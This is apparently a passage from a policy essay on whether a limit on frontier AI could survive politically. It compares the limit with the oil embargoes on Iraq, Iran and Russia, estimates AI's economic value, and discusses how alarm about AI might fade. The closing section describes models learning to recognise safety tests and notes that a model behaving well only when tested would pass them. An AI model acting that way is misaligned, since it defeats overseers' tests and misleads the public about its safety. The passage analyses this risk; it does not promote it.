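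Voters may judge a limit differently from these models. As the limit holds back more benefits, they can experience the loss as a lower income or a treatment they can't get, while the larger future that the limit protects exists only in forecasts. A limit could therefore lose support even while it was still worth keeping by every one of these calculations.

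## Whether embargoed oil really keeps a stable value

The claim that an oil embargo gives up something of stable value conflates three quantities: the market value of the oil, the producer's loss, and the loss to the countries that refuse it. If a producer exports 2 million barrels a day and the world price is $80, its oil has a market value of about $58 billion a year. If some countries refuse the oil and others buy all of it at a discount of $15 a barrel, the producer loses about $11 billion a year. The refusing countries buy the same amount elsewhere, and if longer voyages add $2 a barrel, they lose about $1.5 billion a year.

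The embargo costs the countries that keep it only the $1.5 billion, so that is the figure to compare with B, the benefit forgone by limiting AI. The discount is what a country gains by breaking the embargo. If the world price doubled, the market value of the oil would double too, but the refusing countries might still lose only about $1.5 billion. They would pay far more for oil, but they would have paid that much without the embargo.

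They lose much more if the oil disappears from the market instead of going to other buyers. Everyone then pays a higher price:

price rise = share of world supply lost / responsiveness

When oil gets more expensive, people use less and companies produce more. Responsiveness is the percentage of supply that these changes make up for each 1% rise in price. Replacing cars and opening new oil fields takes time, so responsiveness might be 0.1 at first and 0.6 after several years. With those illustrative figures, losing 3% of world supply would raise the price by 30% at first but only 5% later. If a country spends $100 billion a year on imported oil, its annual loss would shrink from $30 billion to $5 billion, even if the embargo stayed the same.

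### A price that swings without a trend

The price of oil has not been stable. These are rounded annual averages for Brent, the North Sea crude used as a world benchmark, with a second column adjusted for US inflation.

| Year | Price per barrel | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $37 | $140 |
| 1990 | $24 | $57 |
| 1998 | $13 | $24 |
| 2012 | $112 | $153 |
| 2020 | $42 | $51 |
| 2024 | $81 | $81 |

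Adjusted for inflation, oil in 2024 cost about 40% less than in 1980 and about 40% more than in 1990, so there is no obvious trend over the whole period. But the price rose sixfold in the 14 years after 1998, or about 14% a year, so oil embargoed in 1998 would not have kept a stable value. High prices eventually brought in new producers and more efficient cars, and the price fell again, but that correction can take longer than most governments last.

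### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The invasion and the ban together took about 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, more than 6% of world supply. US crude rose from an average of about $19 in July to $36 in October. By February it was back near $20, although the embargo was still in force and Kuwait's wells were burning. Saudi Arabia had raised its output by about 3 million barrels a day, and traders no longer feared that the war would spread to Saudi oilfields.

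So the cost to the refusing countries rose steeply but mostly disappeared within seven months. For most of the 1990s they could buy all the oil they wanted at low prices, so they were under little economic pressure to let Iraq back in. The pressure came from the condition of Iraqi civilians. In December 1996 Iraq began exporting oil under the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days and spend the money on food, medicine and other approved purposes. The Security Council raised the limit to about $5.3 billion in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999.

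Because the ceiling was set in dollars, Iraq could export less oil under it when the price rose. At $12 a barrel, $5.3 billion allowed about 2.4 million barrels a day, more than Iraq's damaged industry could manage for much of 1998. At $24, it allowed half as much. The price more than doubled during 1999, so keeping the ceiling would have held back oil just as buyers wanted more of it. That may have made it easier for the Council to remove the ceiling, but the resolution that did so was also meant to get weapons inspectors back into Iraq, and the Council had already raised the ceiling once while oil was cheap.

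The humanitarian case against the embargo on Iraq was powerful partly because people believed a figure that was probably wrong. In 1999, UNICEF published a survey suggesting that about half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the data, since later surveys found no such rise in child deaths. As in Scher's ratio, perceived costs drove the politics. By early 2000, two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq had resigned in protest.

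Evasion also weakened the embargo. Paul Volcker's inquiry for the UN found that Iraq had smuggled roughly $11 billion of oil and taken another $1.8 billion in surcharges and kickbacks through the programme. Jordan, a poor neighbour, openly bought Iraqi oil far below the market price. Still, the embargo formally lasted almost 13 years and ended because the United States and its allies overthrew the Iraqi government.

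### Iran since 2012

The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. A US law passed the previous winter set penalties for foreign banks that handled payments for the oil, but exempted countries that significantly cut their purchases. About 20 importers, including China, India and Japan, received exemptions and had to requalify every 180 days. Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

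Even the countries that still bought Iranian oil did well, because US rules gave them something like a discount. From 2013, the rules kept much of their payment in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend it mostly on local goods. American shale oil kept costs down for the countries that refused to buy from Iran. US output rose by about 3 million barrels a day between 2011 and 2014, more than twice what Iran had lost.

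The embargo on Iranian oil ended in January 2016, when oil cost less than $30 a barrel. The countries that had refused to buy it had less to gain from lifting the embargo than at almost any other time in the previous decade. They lifted it because Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018 and brought the US sanctions back that November. He gave eight importers temporary waivers, saying he didn't want to drive up the oil price, and ended the waivers in May 2019. Iranian exports fell to a few hundred thousand barrels a day, then recovered to about 1.5 million by 2024, nearly all of it going to China.

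The cycle became much faster in 2026. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. On 20 March the US Treasury licensed the sale of about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil already at sea, according to Schuler's *Trump Administration Unlocks Sanctioned Iranian Oil at Sea* (2026). That is only about a week of the strait's normal oil traffic. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Issues Iran-related General License* (2026) describes the licence as the first general one to allow broad trade in Iranian oil, including imports into the United States.

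Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, defended the licence on the grounds that China was buying the oil at a discount. Geo News' *US temporarily lifts sanctions on Iranian oil at sea* quotes his statement that China was hoarding sanctioned Iranian oil "on the cheap". If other countries could buy it too, they would get the oil and China would lose its discount. On this reasoning, a government can become more willing to suspend an embargo when rivals evade it, because they are already getting what its own side gives up.

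In April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. A temporary peace agreement then brought a 60-day sanctions waiver, due to last until 21 August according to World Oil's *U.S. eases Iran oil sanctions under temporary peace agreement* (2026). The United States later moved the deadline up to 17 July, according to IranOilGas Network's *U.S. ends Iran oil sanctions waiver*. In August it tightened the sanctions again.

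By early December, the Treasury had sanctioned about 1,700 targets since February 2025 and was promising more sanctions (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). It also said that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August (EconoTimes, 2026, *US Treasury says Iran has stopped loading oil since August*). If so, sanctions backed by a navy have stopped Iran from loading oil, which sanctions alone never did.

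The 2012 law requires the US government to check regularly whether other countries supply enough oil for buyers to cut their purchases from Iran. On 28 October it found that they did, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Finds Non-Iranian Oil Supply Meets Iran Sanctions Threshold* (2026). A worldwide limit on frontier AI could hardly include a similar test, because there would be no other supply.

### Russia since December 2022

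The EU banned seaborne Russian crude on 5 December 2022, and the G7 countries and their partners capped its price at $60 a barrel for other buyers. Western companies could ship or insure the oil only if it sold at or below the cap. The cap's designers wanted to reduce Russia's revenue but keep its oil on the market, so that their own countries would avoid another price shock. In the terms used above, they were trying to widen the discount without raising the cost to refusing countries.

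India and China took most of the oil that Europe gave up. In January 2023, price agencies quoted Urals, Russia's main export crude, at more than $30 a barrel below Brent, but the gap had roughly halved by autumn as buyers and tankers became easier to find. The true discount was probably smaller than the quoted one. Using Russian customs records, Tania Babina and colleagues found that crude sold for an average of about $74 a barrel in the first weeks after the cap took effect. Some of the quoted discount probably went to traders and shipping companies.

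The cap's later history is a test of what happens when an embargoed good becomes more valuable. According to Interfax's *EU to lower price cap on Russian oil* (2026), the EU cut the cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026. The second cut came from a formula that sets the cap 15% below the average price of Russian crude over 22 weeks, but leaves it unchanged if the change would be 5% or less. The European Commission's *Commission notice related to the Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/124* (2026) gives an average of $51.90, and 85% of that is $44.10.

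A formula like this loosens the cap as oil becomes more expensive. After the Hormuz crisis, the July 2026 revision could have raised the cap to $58, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). Because the formula sets the cap 15% below the average market price, $58 implies an average of about $68. EU governments suspended the formula and froze the cap at $44.10 for a year, which is 35% below $68. Unnamed EU officials estimated that the freeze would cost Russia €3.5 billion over the year, according to Primorske novice's *Rusija zaradi nespremenjene cenovne kapice za nafto ob več milijard evrov* (2026).

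Russia kept profiting from its oil even though the price cap was stricter on paper. Its revenue from seaborne crude reached €352 million a day in October 2026, the highest since at least January 2022, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026). Total crude revenue rose 19% from September while volumes rose 6%, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Tankers under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil. Wickenden estimates that fully enforcing a $30 cap would have cut Russia's revenue by €3.4 billion that month, nearly as much as EU officials expect from a whole year of the freeze.

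The United States, meanwhile, was easing its restrictions. On 12 March it licensed the sale of Russian oil already at sea, and it extended the waiver in April and May. In October it allowed imports of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, according to Webindia123's *US Treasurys OFAC issues licence permitting Russian-origin diesel fuel imports* (2026). A week later, YAC News' *Trump neutralises US Russia sanctions law* (2026) reported that Trump had waived the main penalties in a new sanctions law 28 days after signing it. The EU was still adding restrictions in November, when it sanctioned another 113 people and organisations for helping to finance the war and supporting the tankers that evade the cap (Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026)).

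### Whether governments relent when oil gets expensive

If a more valuable good is harder to refuse, we would expect governments to loosen oil embargoes mostly when prices are high or rising, but the record is mixed.

| Decision | Oil price at the time | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's ceiling raised, February 1998 | Low and falling | Looser |
| Iraq's ceiling removed, December 1999 | More than doubled in a year | Looser |
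| Iran nuclear deal takes effect, January 2016 | Below $30 | Looser |
| Eight importers get Iran waivers, November 2018 | Four-year high a month earlier | Looser |
| Iran waivers end, May 2019 | Up by about a third since January | Tighter |
| Iranian and Russian oil at sea licensed, March 2026 | Rising steeply | Looser |
| EU freezes its cap on Russian oil, July 2026 | Well above the winter's level | Tighter |

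Three of the five loosenings came during or soon after a large price rise, but so did both tightenings. These seven prominent decisions are too few to estimate an effect from, but the motives are more informative. In November 2018 and March 2026, US officials gave the oil price as their reason. In 1998 and 2016, governments had humanitarian and diplomatic reasons that would have applied at almost any price.

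Smaller concessions also followed the oil price in 2026. Britain postponed a ban on diesel and jet fuel that foreign refineries make from Russian crude, after estimating that the ban could cost British businesses £130 million, according to S&P Global's *EU loosens third-country Russian LNG ban, extends oil price cap in sanctions* (2026). The EU weakened a plan to ban all maritime services for Russian crude. In October, the US government was considering letting legal cargoes travel on sanctioned tankers to reduce freight rates (The Jerusalem Post's *US considers easing sanctions on shadow fleet vessels to cut freight rates*).

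Washington and Brussels faced the same oil market but disagreed about how much harm their restraint toward Russia was preventing, and this split matters most for the argument about AI. A higher oil price makes Russian barrels more useful to importers, but each barrel also pays for more of Russia's war. The harm averted therefore rises with the forgone benefit, much as people who expect alarm to sustain a limit on AI say it will there. *EU proposes freezing Russian oil price cap* (Verhelst, 2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed the freeze to stop Russia from gaining from the price rise. Bessent thought the waivers gave Russia very little extra revenue, because its oil "was always going to China" (Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*).

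### Research on how long sanctions last

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known collection of cases. The 1990 edition covers 115 episodes since 1914 and counts about a third as at least partly successful. The successes lasted about three years on average and the failures about eight. Governments therefore often keep unsuccessful sanctions for many years, which a strong version of the fatigue argument would not predict. The difference in length doesn't show that giving up sooner would have produced more successes, since sanctions normally end once the target gives in.

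Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam (2004) estimated how a change of leader affects the chance that sanctions end, using 272 yearly or part-yearly observations from 47 episodes. A new leader made a large difference in non-democracies but had no clear effect in democracies, perhaps because a new democratic leader relies on many of the same voters as the last one. If that carried over to AI, a limit in a democracy could survive an election more easily than many people fear. However, 47 episodes is a small sample, and none of them involved a good that was growing in value by 60% a year.

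Sanctions can also give leaders and companies reasons to keep them in place. Han Dorussen and Jongryn Mo argued in 2001 that leaders who have publicly promised to keep sanctions suffer politically if they back down, and that domestic firms that gain from the lack of foreign competition lobby to continue them. An oil embargo clearly benefits other oil producers in this way, since they sell more. A limit on frontier AI would hurt most of its developers, except perhaps a leading company whose rivals could no longer catch up.

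The benefits of an embargo may also weaken over time. Sajjad Dizaji and Peter van Bergeijk (2013) modelled how losing oil revenue affects Iran's economy and politics. They found that the loss pushed the country towards democracy for about the first two years, but the effect then faded and eventually reversed as the economy adjusted. In the ratio R, H falls as the target adapts to the sanctions, so an embargo can lose its justification even if it costs its supporters very little.

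Public opinion is a more direct measure of fatigue. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, support for economic sanctions on Russia fell from about 80% in spring 2022 to 72% in autumn 2023, so a large majority still favoured them after the energy crisis. The concessions of 2026 therefore probably had more to do with governments' worries about fuel prices and supplies than with voters turning against sanctions themselves.

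None of this research tests the AI argument directly. Hufbauer and colleagues give each sanctions episode a single rating, on a four-point scale, for its cost to the country imposing the sanctions. A cost that doubled every 18 months would get the same rating as a constant cost if both averaged out to "modest".

### What survives of the contrast

The oil comparison is wrong to treat the value of embargoed oil as stable, but right that the opportunity cost of limiting frontier AI rises. A country that refuses Iraqi or Russian oil can buy something almost identical from Norway or Saudi Arabia, and high prices give other producers a reason to supply more, so its loss is usually largest in the first months. If all the countries able to build frontier AI accept the same limit, nobody can sell their citizens a stronger model. Existing models are a partial substitute, but most people in this debate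 expect the gap between them and what developers could have built to grow. The later section on AI's economic value examines whether they are right.

The contrast is much less useful for predicting how long a limit will last. All three oil embargoes lost force, although none imposed a steadily rising cost on the countries that kept it. The embargo on Iraq weakened because of hunger and smuggling, the first one on Iran ended in a diplomatic bargain, and Russia found other buyers almost immediately. A limit on AI could fail for similar reasons even if its forgone benefits never grew.

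Oil and AI also differ in what defectors gain. A country that buys embargoed oil saves at most the discount, which shrinks when others join in, as it did once Indian refiners began competing for Russian crude. A country that left an agreement on AI would gain the whole difference between the models it could then build and those everyone else was still using. That difference would grow with each year that the others stayed in the agreement.

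## How large AI's economic value is and how fast it is growing

People who argue about AI's economic value often mean different things by it. Some mean what companies spend on building AI, others mean the stock market wealth it has created, and economists usually mean the extra output it lets workers produce. Users also get benefits that GDP does not include. A limit on frontier AI would affect each of these at a different time.

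| Kind of value | What a limit would give up | When people would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on building AI | Some future orders for chips and data centers | Over a year or two, as current projects finish |
| Stock-market wealth | Profits that investors expect from stronger models | Within days |
| Productivity | Extra output from stronger models | Probably after several years |
| Benefits outside GDP | Improvements to free or cheap tools | When the next model would have come out, if they noticed |

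### The construction boom

Spending is the easiest indicator to measure, but it is a cost of AI rather than a benefit. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts capital spending by five large cloud companies at $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027, both roughly double what analysts expected a year earlier. Some of this spending is not for AI.

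*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the data center buildout alone had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used FRB/US, the model Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the economy with and without the spending on data centers and their equipment that exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. That extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

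The effect is small because Furman assumes that 75% of the spending goes on imports, which leaves American producers with about 0.3% of GDP. They spend part of that income, which would normally raise GDP further, but the economy was already near full employment, so in the model the Fed raises interest rates, which reduces housing and other investment. Adding the stock-market gains that came with the buildout brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP and the fall in unemployment to about 0.3 percentage points. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, and he stresses that this is only one model.

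Some of the resources used in the AI buildout would otherwise have been used elsewhere. Furman reports that private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. AI didn't cause all of that fall, but the fall is consistent with Yglesias's objection to treating the whole buildout as extra growth. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, partly blames AI-linked borrowing for a rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates across developed economies in 2026. He expects the rise to reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

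Hatzius also expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, although AI investment is still rising fast. If that investment rose from 1% of GDP to 1.5% and then to 1.8%, it would add 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first year but only 0.3 in the second, before subtracting imports. If it then fell back to 1.5%, it would subtract 0.3 points from growth, even though it would still be well above the initial 1%.

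### Why some headlines credit AI with most of US growth

Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth, according to Fortune (2025). *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment. By contrast, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter of 2026.

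These figures are compatible because each covers only investment or only imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up its spending, including investment, and subtract imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, net exports fall by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the revised third-quarter data. His calculation leaves out data center construction, which is mostly domestic.

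Figures for a single quarter can also mislead, because companies may shift the timing of their purchases. Kommersant linked the surge in imports to a tariff due to take effect on 4 December, which gave companies a reason to buy early. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), added data centers and power facilities to software and computers and then adjusted for trade. It found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the size varied considerably from quarter to quarter. The national accounts have no line for AI, so any such total includes some ordinary software and office computers.

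Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 102 and AI investment rises by 1.3. The headline figure for AI's share of growth is then 65%. If three-quarters of the investment is imported, the domestic part is 0.325, or 16% of growth. Furman said in 2025 that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth. That would reduce AI's share to 8%.

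AI's share of growth also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. If everything else in this example had shrunk by 0.5 instead of growing by 0.7, the same AI investment would have accounted for 163% of growth. Furman's 0.3% avoids this problem because it compares the level of GDP with and without the buildout. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports that economists at the University of Hawaii had reached a similar conclusion by October. They concluded that without the boom the United States would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession.

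### Productivity

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of businesses in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives were using it at about the same time. The Census Bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks, and its headline share counts all firms equally, although large firms are more likely to use AI.

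Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found people using AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. The executives believed that AI had already made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

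*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The paper was published in November but is based mostly on analysis from June. AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects from AI are likely. Soto and colleagues compared industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but it did so before AI as well.

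Economists disagree somewhat about how clearly AI's gains show up in national statistics. Alex Imas had thought that the gains seen in small studies were missing from these statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he now sees signs of AI in the national figures. Furman also sees a small increase, but only "if you squint", and calls the evidence debatable.

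AI can help workers a lot without raising their firm's output much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive but raised their firms' output by less. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back.

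A real productivity gain from AI could be hard to detect in the statistics. Suppose a third of workers use AI and it saves each of them 5% of their time. Output per hour could then rise by about 1.7%. If bottlenecks cancel half of that gain and the rest is spread over three years, AI adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. US productivity growth often changes by more than one percentage point from one year to the next.

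Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, is more pessimistic about the companies buying AI. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* says the financial payoff outside tech is zero. According to Lichtenberg, Slok's evidence is that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at seven big technology companies but are flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Flat margins alone wouldn't prove much, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, but flat revenue per worker is harder to dismiss.

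Slok also says that mainstream companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. If so, most of them would lose almost nothing at first from a limit on frontier AI. Hatzius expects the investment to pay off eventually in productivity and profits, which implies that the loss from a limit would come later.

### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP counts the value of a free chatbot only through things like the advertising that pays for it. Economists try to measure the rest as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplying that by about 82 million regular users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the figure at $172 billion a year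 by early 2026, or about 0.5% of US GDP.

This is similar in size to the AI boom's whole effect on GDP in Furman's simulation, and it grew by 77% between the two estimates. But people were valuing the tools they already had, not the improvements that a limit would hold back.

The surveys may also overstate the benefit to society. A student whose classmates all use AI for their essays might demand a lot of money to stop, because stopping alone would put the student at a disadvantage. If the whole class stopped, each student might accept much less money.

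### Revenue and ability

AI developers' revenue is growing far faster than anything in the national accounts. Anthropic's growth is the best documented. The table gives the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| July 2025 | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
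| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion |

The 2024 figures come from InterCapital, an investment firm, and those for July and the end of 2025 match The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Fortune (2026) reported the May figure. The last two are the company's own figures, reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

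Run rates can overstate a company's annual revenue after a good month, as Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* points out, but Anthropic's actual revenue is broadly consistent with its run rate. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026)) and more than 12 times the figure a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026)).

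Growth in Anthropic's revenue run rate has already slowed, from about 39% a month between the end of 2025 and late May to about 11% a month from then to the end of October. Even at the slower pace, the run rate would more than triple in a year. Anthropic warned in a filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI adds to the economy. A customer who pays $1,000 for a model presumably expects to gain more than that, but some of the gain may come at a competitor's expense. Some of Anthropic's growth may also be business that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. Even counting the company's foreign sales, $81 billion is only about 0.24% of US GDP.

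The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what stronger models add. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a limit had kept Fable 5.2 off the market, a customer using either of the other two models could have handed over about half as many of these projects.

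That is a large loss of ability, but it would not have appeared in the autumn's productivity figures, because Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, after the third quarter had ended, and companies take time to adopt a new model. Gains in the index could therefore be an early sign of economic value, though freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than most jobs.

### What investors have already paid for

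Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. At the end of the first day, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune had put its value at $183 billion in December 2025, and The Next Web reported $965 billion around the end of May. Each time, investors valued the company at 20 to 22 times its annualized revenue.

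Suppose investors who pay that price want a 10% annual return and Anthropic pays no dividends for five years. The company must then be worth $2.8 trillion at the end. If by then it has a profit margin of 25% and a value of 20 times its profits, like other mature technology companies, it will need about $560 billion of revenue a year, or seven times its October run rate. Anthropic is barely profitable today. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) cites an adjusted profit in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St. reported an operating loss of $567 million.

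The same expectations have lifted the whole market. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Soto and colleagues write that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

Share prices are a poor guide to AI's total expected value because they reflect only the profits that shareholders hope to keep. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, society could lose far more from a limit than shareholders do. But investors may also be wrong about the profits. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. Its market value rose from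 under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in less than two weeks, and AI's usefulness cannot have changed that much in that time.

### How a limit would first be felt

On the assumptions above, Anthropic would lose half its value as soon as investors came to believe that a limit would leave it with $280 billion of revenue in five years instead of $560 billion. Its customers would still be using the same models, and its revenue would still be growing. As in the earlier valuation example, asset prices would fall long before any growth was lost.

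A limit's financial effect depends on its design. A developer that trains fewer models spends less, which would reduce the harm to its profits, and coordinated pacing might hardly change what investors expect in five years. But the savings may come slowly. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If it trained fewer models, it would have to sell the spare computing power to customers or pay for chips it couldn't fully use.

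When share prices fall, people feel poorer and spend less, even though the data centers and models remain. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each dollar of stock-market wealth. At that rate, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce annual spending by $270 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP. Chinn says a change in the expected "policy environment" is one thing that could lower AI share prices. Goldman estimates that the AI wealth effect has added about 0.25% of GDP over the past year, close to the 0.3% that the stock market contributes in Furman's model.

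In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) of the Atlanta Fed projected that consumption would decline substantially if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. They combined data on who owns shares with estimates of how strongly households react to losing wealth.

If the data-center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, according to Furman's model. That slowdown would be far from a recession. But the model assumes that a bust reverses the boom's effects, only faster, and real busts can be worse. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that complicated financing makes it hard to tell who would bear the losses. AI-linked borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's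 Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

Capital Economics, a consultancy, also expects a retreat in AI investment to slow the US economy without causing a recession, as long as demand for AI services stays firm (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). A limit on new models could meet that condition if customers kept using the existing ones, but shutting down chips would not. The consultancy thinks Taiwan and Korea would suffer more than the US because they make the equipment. That could complicate an international limit, which would need help from the countries that make the chips.

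Officials might also struggle to say how far the limit was responsible for a crash. By 16 November the Nasdaq index was more than 10% below its record of 6 October, even though no limit was in force, because investors were worried about AI's returns and high share prices. That day Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, described three scenarios its staff were studying, including a slump after AI failed to deliver the profits investors expected (ifeng's *美联储主席警告：美国AI热潮若落空，美股恐大跌、失业率攀升* (2026)). A government that adopted a limit shortly before such a slump would probably be blamed for all of it. If it waited until afterwards, the limit would destroy less shareholder wealth because share prices would already have fallen.

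The missing growth would come later. Suppose stronger models would have added 0.1 points to growth in the first year of a limit, 0.2 in the second, and so on. GDP would be about 0.1% lower than otherwise after one year, 0.6% lower after three and 1.5% lower after five. In Furman's reversal, lost spending is about 0.5% of GDP after one year and 0.75% after two, and should then fade as interest rates fall and workers find other jobs. On these numbers, missing growth would become the larger loss in about the fourth year. By then, people who lost money on AI shares would have had several years to try to get the limit repealed.

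## Whether danger becomes visible in time and whether alarm lasts

Voters who are afraid of AI will resist shareholders who want a limit repealed. That fear can sustain a limit only if stronger models are more dangerous, people notice, and their concern lasts from one renewal to the next. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that stronger models can do more harm. The models of 2023 could not have broken into other companies' systems as agents did in July. It is much less clear that people will notice in time, and most of the evidence on how long concern lasts comes from other issues.

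### Why people may not see the danger

The danger from AI can grow for years without visible signs. If the chance of a major AI disaster is 1% this year and doubles every year, it reaches 16% in the fifth year, yet there is a 72% chance that all five years pass without a disaster. Voters who judge AI by its record would then see no disasters, even though the risk had grown.

Precautions that work also look unnecessary afterwards. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the year 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated. Nobody could show them the failures that the repairs had prevented. AI developers who block requests for help with biological weapons have the same difficulty showing what they prevented.

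Safety tests could reveal a danger before it does harm, but models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models had. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them, and the public would hear that it was safe.

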